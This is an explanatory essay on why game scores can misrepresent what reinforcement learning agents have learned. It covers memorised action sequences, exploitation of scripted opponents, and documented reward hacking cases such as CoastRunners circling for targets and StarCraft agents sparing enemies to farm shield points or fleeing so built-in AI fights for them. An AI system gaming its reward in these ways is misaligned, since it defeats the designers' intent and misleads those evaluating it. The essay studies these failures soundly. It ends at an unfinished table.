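# Why game scores mislead about what a reinforcement learning agent has learned

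## What a game score measures and what it leaves out

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Video games have been one of the field's main testing grounds since the early 2010s because a game supplies a long series of situations to deal with, runs much faster than real time on a computer, and keeps score. Researchers therefore tend to report a program's performance as an average score. A program with a high average may have learned the game, or it may have found a corner of the screen where nothing can hit it, but readers tend to take the high average as a sign that it has learned the game.

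### One game and the vocabulary

In Seaquest, a game for the Atari 2600 home console, the player steers a submarine that fires torpedoes. The Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains the research version, describes the goal on its *Seaquest* page as retrieving as many divers as possible while dodging or shooting sharks and enemy submarines. Oxygen falls at a constant rate, so the player has to surface before it runs out, but loses one diver by surfacing with fewer than six aboard. Touching anything except a diver destroys the submarine.

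An enemy is worth 20 points at first and a diver 50. Each time the player surfaces with a full load of six divers, an enemy's value rises by 10, up to 90, and a diver's by 50, up to 1,000. Leftover oxygen earns a bonus.

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each moment it receives an observation, here the picture on the screen, and takes an action, here a joystick input. The points that follow are its reward. An episode is one game, from the reset to the loss of the last submarine. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes (formally, a function that assigns each action a probability in each situation). Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward per episode, which is called the return, or simply the score.

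An agent could score 2,000 in Seaquest by shooting a hundred sharks at 20 points each, without rescuing a full load of divers. It could also reach that score by rescuing three full loads, worth 300, 600 and 900 points, and getting the rest from a few sharks and leftover oxygen.

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained several standard agents on a reimplementation of Seaquest, giving them lists of objects instead of pixels. They also counted the divers each agent rescued, which the score alone would not have shown. The standard agents mostly shot enemies. The team's own system, which learned fighting, rescuing and surfacing as separate skills with separate rewards, rescued more divers and also scored higher. Emunds and colleagues describe the standard agents as prone to reward hacking, which means collecting reward in a way that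 misses the purpose of the task. The label fits a little loosely here, since these agents also scored fewer points than they could have.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

Seaquest is one of dozens of games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), the software that made Atari games a standard test. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues built it on an Atari console emulator (*The Arcade Learning Environment*, 2012). The agent has 18 actions, since each of the joystick's nine positions comes with or without the fire button. It observes a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and its reward at each step is typically the change in the game's score since the previous step.

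The emulated console draws 60 frames a second, but agents rarely act on every frame. Under frame skipping, the agent picks an action and the software repeats it for the next few frames. Bellemare and colleagues used five frames, or 12 decisions a second. The current default for Seaquest is four, or 15 decisions a second. Many agents also receive the last few screens stacked together, because a single screen does not show which way a shark is swimming.

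Bellemare and colleagues used game scores because they wanted a test that the experimenters had not designed themselves. Outside companies had made hundreds of Atari games that people found interesting enough to pay for, and each game already had a scoring rule. The ALE could turn a game into a reinforcement learning problem just by reading the score and detecting the end of play, without a judge or a hand-written marking scheme. Two laboratories could then compare their scores.

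"The Arcade Learning Environment: An Evaluation Platform for General Agents" compares learning methods. Each method was tuned on five games and then tested on fifty others, where it had to learn each game from scratch. An average score over many games is a reasonable measure for that purpose, because a method that learns to score well in fifty unfamiliar games has some generality. This doesn't justify treating one trained agent's score in one game as a description of what that agent does.

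The published score also differs somewhat from the quantity the agent trained on. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that almost all agents rescale their rewards in some way. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), the DeepMind program that reached human-level scores in a large fraction of the games in 2015, kept only the sign of each reward, so every gain counted as 1. A 20-point shark and a 1,000-point diver therefore counted the same in training, although the published score includes their full values. Agents also usually train on a discounted sum, in which a reward counts for less the later it arrives, but researchers evaluate them on the plain total.

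### Scores on a human scale

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the usual formula:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Here "random" is the average score of a player that presses buttons at random, and "human" is the average score of a person after two hours with the game. A normalized score of 0 means the agent does no better than random, and 1, or 100%, means it matches the human. The reference scores are fixed numbers that DeepMind published with DQN in 2015. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the Seaquest reference scores as 68.4 for random play and 42,054.7 for a professional player.

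Agents now clear that human mark easily in most games. Ma, Nabati and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces*, trained an agent that averages 31.33 times the human level over 56 games. Its Seaquest score is about 144,620. The early results look tiny beside it:

| Player | Seaquest score | Human-normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random play (2015 reference) | 68.4 | 0% |
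| Human beginner, Bellemare and colleagues | 156 | 0.2% |
| Best learning agent of 2012, Bellemare and colleagues | 665 | 1.4% |
| Professional player (2015 reference) | 42,054.7 | 100% |
| Agent of Ma and colleagues | 144,620 | 344% |

The best learning agent of 2012 scored more than four times as much as the human in its own study, in games that stopped after five minutes, but its score is tiny next to the professional's. Whether an agent is "better than a human" therefore depends heavily on which human it is compared with. This is also true of the highest-scoring agents. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* reports agents that average more than 10,000% of the two-hour human's score but still fall well short of human world records. Bellemare and colleagues also worried about comparing agents with humans because people often play without trying to maximise the score.

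The averages can also mislead. The mean is 31.33 but the median is only 4.09, so a handful of games must be pulling the mean up. In Krull, one of those games, the professional scored 2,665.5 and random play 1,598. Dividing by that narrow gap gives the agent's 385,510 a human-normalized score of roughly 360. With those reference scores, Krull alone supplies about a fifth of the 56-game mean. Many researchers now prefer the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Ma and colleagues' agent reaches 4.98 on that measure. *Beyond the Rainbow* (Clark et al., 2025) reports 7.6 over a set of 60 games, from an agent that trains on a desktop PC within 12 hours.

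Some Atari games are still hard for agents. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) tested a new agent on ten games that earlier researchers had identified as especially hard. Its mean score was 0.54 of the human level, and its median was 0.69. In five of the games, no agent outscored the human, and in Pitfall! no agent finished with a score above zero.

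*AtariBench* (2026) compared general-purpose vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, with agents that had each trained on a single game. The single-game agents came first in 14 of 16 games. Each run lasted only 30 seconds, and the game carried out every action exactly as given. Under those conditions, an agent can score well by repeating a well-practiced sequence of opening moves, so the ranking is better evidence of which models score more points than of which ones respond to what is on the screen.

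### How a high score and skilled play come apart

Two kinds of policy can produce the same score. A closed-loop policy chooses actions based on what the agent observes during play. For example, when a shark appears on the left, the submarine turns and fires. An open-loop policy chooses actions from the time step alone, or from no input at all. It might press fire at step 40 whatever the screen shows.

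An open-loop policy sounds hopeless, and in most of life it would be. But the original ALE is deterministic, which means that the same actions from the same start always give the same result. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page warns that agents can reach state-of-the-art scores by memorising a sequence of actions "while completely ignoring observations from the environment". (The current default settings make the game repeat the previous action now and then, a device known as sticky actions, to spoil this.)

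A score also depends on the opponent. In Pong and Tennis, the agent plays against a scripted opponent, which follows fixed, hand-written rules and does not learn. The computer's army is also scripted in the StarCraft battles that researchers use to test teams of agents. Ma and colleagues' agent scores 21 in Pong, the maximum, which means it beats the console's paddle without losing a point, but we don't know how it would do against any other opponent.

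A degenerate policy is one that scores well through a simple routine that uses little or none of what the game shows, or through one weakness of the game or the opponent. It can take at least four forms:

1. The agent replays a memorised sequence of actions, which works because the game never varies.
2. The agent sits in a safe spot and repeats one action, such as firing.
3. The agent has a trick that beats this particular opponent every time and might fail against any other.
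4. The agent has found a loop or a bug that keeps paying points, and it never gets on with the rest of the game.

Agents that score well without needing to see the screen call for different checks from agents that use it but have only narrow skills. An agent that replays a sequence of moves or fires from a corner would score about the same with the screen covered. Other agents do respond to what is on the screen, but lack the wider competence that a reader would assume from the score. For example, an agent may need excellent timing to beat a scripted opponent with one trick, and an agent that repeats a loop to collect points may dodge everything in its path.

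In Tennis, an agent can score higher by not playing than by playing badly. Bellemare and colleagues observed in 2012 that a "degenerate agent" could play for ever by refusing to serve, and that a player that did nothing outscored their learning agents because it never lost a point. In the results of Ma and colleagues, three of the seven agents score exactly 0.00 in Tennis, with no spread, and two others score −1.69 and −2.34. Refusing to serve would produce exact zeros, but the scores cannot confirm that the three agents did this. If they did, they rank above agents that played and lost.

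Machado and colleagues warn that score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress". They point out that in some games an agent can maximise its score by getting stuck in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal. They still used score because it was the most common measure, and most of the field has done the same.

A low score can also hide what an agent has learned. Lintunen and Machado's agent never got a positive score in Pitfall!, so by score it did no better than an agent that had learned nothing useful about the game. But when the researchers let their agent's learned skills run without interruption, they found one that crosses a deadly puddle, another that leaps over holes and climbs back up each time it falls in, and a third that travels underground.

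When an agent is reported to play Seaquest at 344% of the professional level, the score shows that it collected more points than the professional did under the stated conditions. Readers may also take the score to mean that the agent does this by watching for sharks, monitoring its oxygen and picking up divers, and that it would keep doing so if the sharks arrived in a different order. That is a claim about what the agent has learned, and it needs evidence beyond the score.

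## Why maximising score can produce fixed routines: the theory

An agent trained only on score might settle into a fixed routine for several separate reasons. Each reason depends on its own assumptions about the game, the opponent or the training method, so a change that removes one can leave the others in place.

### Replaying a recorded game

Suppose a game is deterministic and always starts in the same state. Then for every policy, however sophisticated, there is a fixed list of actions that scores at least as well. The proof is short:

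1. Let an agent with any policy play one game, and write down its actions in order.
2. Restart the game and feed it the same list. The start is the same, so the first action leads to the same second state and the same reward as before. The second action then leads to the same third state, and so on to the end. The replay earns exactly the original score.
3. If the policy chooses partly at random, different games produce different lists. The policy's average score is an average over those lists, so at least one list scores no worse than the average.
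4. All of this applies to the best possible policy too, so some fixed list reaches the best possible score.

The proof also needs games of limited length and a player that can keep count of the time steps. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, state the result for teams, where each member needs to know only the time step and which member it is (they also trained StarCraft teams this way, some of which won most of their battles). Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations*, give a formal definition of such a policy. If H is the history of actions and observations up to time t, a policy π is open-loop when

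π_t(H) = π_t(H′) for every time t and every pair of histories H and H′.

Most Atari agents have no clock, but they can still repeat a memorised run if each moment in it has a different screen, by learning which button to press for each screen. *First return, then explore* (2020) mentions this kind of memorising, along with fixed action sequences, as a way to get high scores in deterministic Atari games. Such an agent is technically closed-loop, because its actions depend on the screen, but it may have no useful response to a screen that wasn't in that run.

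The proof shows that an agent can get a top score in such a game without looking at the screen, but not that trained agents do memorise. A five-minute game at 12 decisions a second has 3,600 decisions, and with 18 actions to choose from each time there are 18^3,600 possible lists of actions, so a perfect list can exist without any training method ever finding it. An agent that does read the screen could reach the same score.

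Memorising can still work quite well in practice. Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm that stores the histories it has tried in a tree and follows the best one found so far, with an occasional random deviation. Because nothing varies, one visit to a branch is enough to learn how many points it yields. The Brute averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, against 673 for DQN with the same amount of play. But in Freeway it scored only 1.1, against 32.2 for DQN.

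### How randomness changes the argument

Randomness breaks the proof at step 2, because the replay may not lead to the same states. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives an example with two moves, each up or down. Going down first scores 20, whatever the second move is. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, going up next scores 30 and going down scores 0. In the other, these scores are reversed. A fixed plan that starts with up therefore averages 15, so the best fixed plan is to start with down and score 20. An agent that can see which state it has reached can go up first, choose the right second move and score 30 every time.

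Sticky actions add this kind of uncertainty to Atari games. When Machado and colleagues gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each step, the Brute's average score in Space Invaders fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's barely changed, from 673 to 687. *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow, though both still learn and Rainbow stays ahead. A smaller drop like this is harder to interpret, because some of it could come from less reliable controls.

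Randomising only the start of a game still leaves room for memorised routines. Some researchers begin each test game with a random number of idle steps, from 0 to k. The game is deterministic after that, so an agent could cover every case with k + 1 memorised lists of actions, and would need to look only once, to tell which start it had been given. Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still do well under this scheme.

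Sticky actions can't disturb an agent that always chooses the same action, because the repeated action and the new one are identical. In *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018) had the game replay the previous action with 25% probability, and some of their programs still did little except repeat one action.

More generally, randomness rewards looking only if it changes which action is best. For a single decision, let r(a, ω) be the reward for action a when chance turns out as ω, and let E stand for the average over chance. The gain from seeing ω before acting is

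E[max_a r(a, ω)] − max_a E[r(a, ω)].

In the survey's example, this is 30 − 15 = 15 for an agent that has already gone up. It is zero whenever the same action is best for every chance outcome. For example, if firing from the corner is the best move wherever the sharks appear, scattering them at random makes no difference.

Maynard-Zhang and colleagues prove something similar for a simple noisy control system in which the controller's actions affect how much it can observe. When observations carry little information, no policy beats the best fixed plan by more than a constant total amount, however long the run. When they carry a lot, the best policy's advantage grows in proportion to the length of the run. In an intermediate range, a controller that acts on its current best estimate gains at most a constant amount over the fixed plan, while one that occasionally probes for information would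 gain steadily. The system is a one-variable equation, much simpler than a video game, but the result shows that noise alone is not enough to make a fixed plan bad.

### Best responses to one opponent

In a two-player game, the agent's score also depends on its opponent. Let V(μ, ν) be the agent's expected score when it plays policy μ and its opponent plays policy ν, and assume the game is zero-sum, so that one side's gain is the other's loss.

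If ν never changes, the opponent is effectively part of the game's machinery. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a Princeton dissertation, makes this point for opponents whose moves depend only on the current state. Write b for the opponent's move and P for the probabilities of the next state s′. From the agent's side, the game then behaves like a one-player game with

P_ν(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b ν(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b).

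Training on score in this one-player game is a search for a best response to ν:

BR(ν) = argmax_μ V(μ, ν).

No other opponent appears in that formula. To ask how the agent would fare against the opponent best suited to beating it, we need its exploitability:

Expl(μ) = V* − min_ν V(μ, ν), where V* = max_μ min_ν V(μ, ν).

V* is the value of the game, the expected score that perfect play can guarantee. It is 0 in a symmetric game. A policy with zero exploitability has an expected score of at least V* against any opponent.

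Rock-paper-scissors shows how far apart the two can be. Score a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and take an opponent that plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of +0.25. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors earns −0.25, so uniform random play, which mixes all three equally, earns 0. Then let the opponent switch to scissors every time:

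| Policy | Against the 50/25/25 opponent | Against always scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.25 | −1 | 1 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent starts out playing uniformly at random and trains against the first opponent. If it plays paper with probability p and scissors with probability q, its average score is 0.25 × (p − q), which is highest when p reaches 1. Successful training therefore steadily raises the score while turning a player that nobody can beat on average into one that loses every round to an opponent that always plays scissors.

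This depends on the opponent not adapting. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues tested fixed policies against 43 programs from old programming competitions, many of which look for patterns in the other player's moves. Always playing paper lost an average of 613.5 points per 1,000-round match, and 999.2 against the program that exploited it most. Uniform random play broke even. A scripted game opponent is much closer to the 50/25/25 player. It may react to the agent's moves, but its rules stay the same however often the agent beats it. If the computer's paddle in Pong can never reach a particular shot, a best response can play that shot for every point.

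Low exploitability isn't the same as skill either. Uniform random play can't be exploited, but it never exploits its opponents. Greenberg, by contrast, was the strongest of the 43 programs, winning 288 points per match on average and losing only 3.65 to the program that did best against it. Lanctot and colleagues conclude that a good agent needs both a high average return and robustness to an opponent trying to beat it.

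Exploitability is also a rather coarse measure, since it reflects only how a player does against the worst possible opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a strong chess player who has one losing line with a player who always resigns. Both are maximally exploitable, because each has some opponent who beats them every time, even though the first is a much better player.

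### Selection on average return

Training can end up at a high-scoring routine even when a better policy exists. Wilson and colleagues attribute their one-action programs to the way evolution selected them. Their method kept one program at a time, made nine mutated copies, and replaced the original with any copy that scored at least as well. Only the score for the whole episode counted, so a mutation that led to one excellent dodge and then a blunder would lose to a program that repeated the same safe action all game.

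Suppose that in a shooting game, sitting in a corner and firing averages 1,000 points. Roaming the screen while dodging shots and choosing targets would average 3,000, but an agent that has learned to roam and hasn't yet learned to dodge averages 400. Selection is based on current scores, so it favours the corner policy over the half-trained one, and the 3,000-point policy never develops. The corner policy is a local optimum, which means it scores higher than every policy a small change away but lower than some policy that differs from it more.

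Training can get stuck on a fixed routine only if the policy changes in small steps and half-learned versions of a better strategy score below the routine. When each step raises the score, selection on average return can build a complicated strategy. In Boxing, Wilson and colleagues evolved a program that follows its opponent and pins it against the ropes, probably because each small improvement in tracking immediately lands a few more punches.

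The argument is strongest for evolution, where selection depends on the result of a whole game. DQN and its relatives learn from individual steps, so in principle they can credit one good dodge even in a bad game. But they can learn only from what they have tried, and the usual exploration method, epsilon-greedy, is weak. The agent follows its current policy most of the time and takes a random action with a small probability, often 5%.

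Defazio and Graepel (2014), in *A Comparison of Learning Algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that a single random action hardly changes anything at 12 decisions a second. In Space Invaders, the ship very rarely crossed from one end of its range to the other while exploring. In Seaquest, random exploration didn't lead the submarine to surface for air and dive again. A rough calculation suggests why. Six of the 18 actions move the submarine upward, so an agent whose policy is to stay down makes a random upward move about once in 60 decisions. If surfacing took ten such moves in a row, the chance of starting that run at any given moment would be about 1 in 600 quadrillion.

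Even reaching the surface by luck might not help, because the agent loses a diver if it surfaces with fewer than six. Defazio and Graepel also tried holding each random action for up to six decisions in Seaquest. Holding for two decisions sometimes scored slightly higher than holding for one, though the difference was close to the noise, and longer holds mostly lowered the score.

Late rewards also count for less in training. Defazio and Graepel normally multiplied a reward's weight by 0.993 for each decision of delay. At 12 decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away keeps 43% of its weight, and one a minute away keeps 0.6%. Shooting a shark in front of the torpedo tube earns points immediately, while the reward for a full load of divers comes only after the agent has collected all six and surfaced.

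Machado and colleagues point out that random moves in Pitfall! and Tennis lose points more often than they gain them, so many simpler agents learn to stay put. More advanced agents sometimes overcome this. So unlike the replay proof, the argument from average return describes only a tendency, which better exploration or a longer time horizon can weaken.

### Many policies share one score

Many different policies can get the same score. The Atari 2600 has 1,024 bits of working memory, so it has up to 2^1024 possible states. In a five-minute game, an agent that makes 12 decisions a second chooses actions in at most 3,600 of them. If the game is deterministic, two policies that choose the same actions in those states get the same score, even if they differ in every other state. Randomness can lead the agent to more states, but still only a tiny fraction of the total.

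Policies that behave very differently can also get the same average score. Against an opponent that picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, every policy averages 0. A player who always chooses paper does as well on average as an expert at predicting other players, because this opponent's moves can't be predicted.

A complete record of an agent's behaviour would rule out many accounts of how it works internally, but it wouldn't settle which one is right. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained several neural networks to imitate the same expert, changing only the random starting weights. To find networks that behaved identically, they used a model checker, a program that works through the possible outcomes in a formal model of the environment. Some of those networks still differed in which inputs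 influenced their choices most. A combination of such networks could also cope better with a changed environment than a single one, which suggests that the hidden differences can matter once conditions change. The study measured influence with only one method, and it needed a full formal model of the task, which doesn't exist for most video games.

Scoring the agent again under different conditions rules out some of the candidates. For example, always playing paper and playing uniformly at random score the same on average against the uniform opponent, but one match against an opponent that always plays scissors distinguishes them.

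### The objection that score is the goal

One could object that nothing has gone wrong in any of these cases, because the designers rewarded points and the agent earned them. On this view, if the designers wanted the agent to rescue divers or beat a variety of opponents, they should have rewarded that.

This is mostly right as an account of the training. Always playing paper is the best strategy against an opponent that plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, and any other strategy scores less on average. Fixed plans are also an accepted engineering method. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a popular control method that plans a sequence of actions without accounting for future observations, carries out the first action and then plans again. It works especially well when the system is deterministic.

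A routine can even be a real discovery about the game. One author of the Atari evolution paper tried an evolved program's crouching punch by hand in Kung-Fu Master, scored better than with normal play, and now uses no other attack in that game. The objection is weaker when the agent is stuck in a local optimum, because it has then also missed available points.

The objection defends the score as an achievement, meaning the number of points the agent collected in a particular game, against a particular opponent, under particular rules. That reading is right, whether or not the agent used what was on the screen, when the test conditions are the ones that matter, as in a contest for the highest score on a fixed game or a search for the best sequence of moves in a system that never varies.

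People often use the score as evidence of ability instead. How good the evidence is depends on how likely the same score would be without the ability:

strength of evidence = P(score | agent has the ability) / P(score | agent lacks it)

If a memorised sequence or a trick against one scripted opponent would score just as well, the ratio is close to 1 and the score is almost no evidence of the ability, however high it is. If no simple routine comes near the score, and the starts and opponents vary, the ratio can be large and the ordinary reading is reasonable. Ruling out simple routines takes some work because people don't always guess in advance which ones will score well.

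Benchmark results usually need to be read as claims about an agent's ability. According to Machado and colleagues, the ALE was originally a test of general competency, but its deterministic version doesn't effectively separate agents with robust closed-loop policies from brittle ones that memorise. If a researcher cites a score from that version as progress towards general competency, the fact that the agent earned the points it was trained to earn doesn't support the claim.

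## What researchers saw when they watched agents play

The most direct way to find out whether an agent relies on a simple routine is to watch it play. Several research teams have done this, mostly with Atari agents, and often found routines that nobody would have guessed from the scores. In one early case, Defazio and Graepel watched videos of the agents they had trained for their 2014 comparison of learning algorithms.

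### Six algorithms on 55 games

Defazio and Graepel compared six algorithms on 55 Atari games. Five of the algorithms (SARSA, Q-learning, GQ, R-learning and actor-critic) are designed to maximize reward over the long run. The sixth, ETTR, is designed only to reach the next points as soon as possible. They left ETTR out of ten games, such as Pong and Tennis, where gaining points isn't the main incentive. They ran each algorithm five times per game, training it for 5,000 episodes and then testing the learned policy for 500. This produced 1,600 trained agents and 800,000 test episodes, before they discarded the runs in which learning broke down.

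Four of the algorithms had nearly the same average score. With SARSA's average set to 1.00, ETTR scored 1.03, actor-critic 0.99 and R-learning 0.96. Q-learning and GQ scored lower, at 0.82 and 0.65.

All six algorithms were linear, which limited what their agents could learn. An agent saw the screen as a grid of 14 by 16 blocks and knew only which of eight colours appeared in each block, which makes 1,792 yes-or-no features. To judge an action a on screen s, it added up learned weights:

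Q(s, a) = Σ_i θ_{a,i} · φ_i(s)

Here φ_i(s) is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't, and θ_{a,i} is the weight of that feature for that action. Each feature contributes separately, so an agent can learn to fire more when something appears on the left, but not to fire exactly when a shark is level with the submarine, because that depends on two positions together. It also gets only one screen at a time, so it can't see motion. These agents could hardly have learned to play Seaquest well, so some of the crudeness in the videos comes from their design.

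In most of the games they watched, Defazio and Graepel saw agents use a very simple sequence of movements while holding down the fire button. The SARSA agents in Seaquest usually held the button down while alternating between down-left and down-right. In Krull, an agent could get a very high score by jumping over and over.

In Gopher, the player guards carrots against a burrowing gopher. The actor-critic agent walked to a fixed point to the right of its starting position and then kept pressing fire. Defazio and Graepel attributed this routine's success to the game's simplistic enemy. The agent had no clock, so it must have used the screen to tell when it had reached its spot, but it may have needed the screen very little after that.

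Training can fail to find even a simple routine, as it sometimes did in Zaxxon, a game of flying and shooting. The player's ship starts on the left and crashes after ten seconds, with a score of zero, unless it moves to the centre. A person would work this out in a game or two. With every algorithm, the agent in some runs never learned to move over, or learned to and later forgot, because the crash comes so long after the moves that would have prevented it.

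### Two ways to play Seaquest

The most informative videos are probably those of Seaquest. Most algorithms produced agents that moved the submarine to the bottom of the screen, where it is safest. The ETTR agent stayed near the surface, where it could collect more points but faced more dangers.

The difference comes from ETTR's training objective, which is to minimise the expected number of steps until the next reward, regardless of what happens afterwards. Losing a submarine therefore matters only because it delays that reward. The other algorithms' objectives also include later rewards, so their training favours staying alive.

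Defazio and Graepel saw no significant loss of score from ETTR's lack of caution in the games they looked at. This is possible because a score is roughly the rate of scoring multiplied by the time survived. An agent that earns 4 points a second and lasts 50 seconds scores 200, and so does an agent that earns 2 points a second and lasts 100. Someone who saw only the two totals could not tell that one agent was reckless and the other timid, or that the reckless one's score would drop more if the enemies near the surface became deadlier.

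The evidence that the scores were close is fairly weak, though, because even in games with stable results, scores often swung by 50% in either direction between runs of the same algorithm. A moderate drop in score could have gone unnoticed. The difference in behaviour is much easier to see than any difference in score.

### Loops that never run out of points

In *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (2014), Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin evolved neural networks for 61 Atari games, with 100 networks in each of 150 generations. Each network played one episode, and the highest scorers were most likely to have offspring. The team then published videos of some of the best networks.

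In Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull, the evolved agents found loops that would have kept earning points for ever. Their scores were finite only because the researchers stopped every episode after 50,000 frames, or just under 14 minutes. The score from such a loop is the points per cycle times the number of cycles that fit in the time limit, so doubling the limit would have roughly doubled the score without any change in the agent.

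In the Krull loop, the player survives an encounter with a giant spider, the Widow of the Web, and earns an extra life. The player then loses that life while crossing a desert on horseback and returns to the web. Hausknecht and colleagues suspect a design flaw, since most Atari games award extra lives at score thresholds that get increasingly far apart. The method that found the loop scored 23,890 in Krull, against about 3,372 for the best earlier learning agent. Ma and colleagues' agent scored far higher and may have used a similar loop, but confirming this would require watching it play.

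The Elevator Action agent repeats a series of timed jumps and ducks, dodging bullets and defeating enemies. In the video, a bullet sometimes touches the player and the death animation begins, but the player survives, possibly because of a bug in the game.

Down to its last carrot, the evolved Gopher agent hits the gopher each time it attacks. According to Hausknecht and colleagues, this takes such quick reactions that a person would struggle to keep it up. The actor-critic agent also stayed in one place and kept hitting, so the two look much alike on video. But the evolved agent responds to what the gopher does, while the actor-critic agent repeats one action and relies on the gopher to run into it. ETTR outscored the other algorithms in Gopher, so the fixed routine wasn't the best a linear agent could do. Defazio and Graepel noted, without drawing a firm conclusion, that several of ETTR's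 best games call for reacting to movement right next to the player.

Some of the other evolved routines did not involve loops. In Kung-Fu Master, an agent sat still and attacked whoever came near, much like the evolved program with the crouching punch. It scored 99,800, while the best human score the team could find was 65,130. Exploiting a game in a way its designers never intended does not always produce a high score. In Beam Rider, an agent flicked the joystick left and right to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it, but it had to leave this safe position to shoot, and it scored far less than the best human player.

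### A deeper network and a bug in Q*bert

If linear agents play crudely because of their design, a more capable network might do better. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used almost the same network as DQN, with about 1.7 million weights and four stacked screens as input. They trained it with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, the computer makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to each copy's weights, plays one episode with each, and takes a weighted average of the best 50 to form the next network. They ran the training three times on each of eight games.

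In Seaquest, most runs produced an agent that dived to the bottom and fired left and right, hitting an enemy now and then, until it ran out of oxygen. SARSA had found essentially the same routine with its coarse grid of colours, so the limits of a linear agent can't be the whole explanation. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe the routine as a local optimum that is easy to reach and hard to leave, because it scores much better than random play.

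The three runs averaged 2,850, 1,203 and 947 points, which is low by today's standards and far below the professional's score. An agent that never surfaced would earn only 20 points per enemy. It would need more than 7,000 hits to match Ma and colleagues' agent, so their agent is almost certainly doing something else. Researchers can use a score to rule out a particular routine once they have seen the routine and estimated how much it can earn.

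In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase them. One agent collected some points, stopped trying to complete the level, and waited for an enemy to come next to it. It then jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too, and the points for killing it earned back the lost life, so the agent could repeat this.

Another agent found a bug. It completed the first level and then hopped about, seemingly at random. The platforms began to blink, but the game didn't move on to the next level, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues couldn't explain why.

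They tested this agent 30 times with the same weights, varying only the random number of idle steps, up to 30, at the start of each episode. It scored low in 22 of the 30 episodes. The mean was 263,242 and the standard deviation 433,050. If the other eight episodes each earned close to a million, the 22 low ones must have averaged a few thousand, and no episode came near the mean. Someone who watched a single episode would conclude that the agent had broken the game if it was one of the eight, but would see nothing remarkable otherwise.

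Clips can also make an agent look better than it is. The best Breakout agent in the study knocked a hole in one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, which earns many points quickly and looks like expert play. From other starting conditions, the same agent quickly lost. It averaged 105.7 points, with a standard deviation of 158.

### Flaws in the score and weaknesses in the opponent

Many of the best-known examples of this kind circulated for years as anecdotes. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by machine-learning systems, most of them taken directly from the researchers involved. In two of the game examples, agents exploited how the designers had defined the reward.

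The first example is CoastRunners, a boat racing game that OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described. (Dharna and colleagues call it an Atari game, but it ran on OpenAI's Universe software.) The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the course, yet on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

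The second comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles that researchers use to test teams of agents. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that grow back. Destroying a unit with h hit points and s shield points before its shields grow back earns h + s. If the agents first strip its shields n times, letting them grow back each time, they earn h + (n + 1)s. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to do this, sparing enemies they could have destroyed.

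These cases differ from that of the Gopher agent that stood still and fired. The player's task in Gopher is to keep the gopher away from the carrots, and the score rewards doing that. The agent's routine works because the gopher is predictable, and a cleverer gopher might defeat it. In CoastRunners, faster opponents wouldn't change the agent's behavior, because it isn't trying to beat them, so OpenAI would have to change what earns points. An agent that exploits a flaw in the score can collect points while losing or without ever finishing, whereas one that exploits a weak opponent still wins by the ordinary rules.

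Agents can also exploit a flawed score and a weak opponent together. In the shield example, the reward is flawed, but the agents also need an enemy too weak to punish them for waiting. The Q*bert agent that jumped off the edge needed an enemy that would follow it and a rule that replaced the lost life.

A routine can also depend on a gap in the software. In early StarCraft experiments that rewarded only the result and not the damage along the way, the agents' reward rose steadily, so the researchers thought training was going well until they watched the agents play. Jakob Foerster, one of the team, recalled that the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over the units and fought rather well. This is a strong argument for watching agents play, because another metric might not have revealed the problem. A count of victories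 would have exposed the agents that spared their enemies, but not these agents, because the built-in AI was winning for them.

It helps to ask what change would put an end to each routine:

| Routine | What it depends on | A change that should end it |
|---|---|---|
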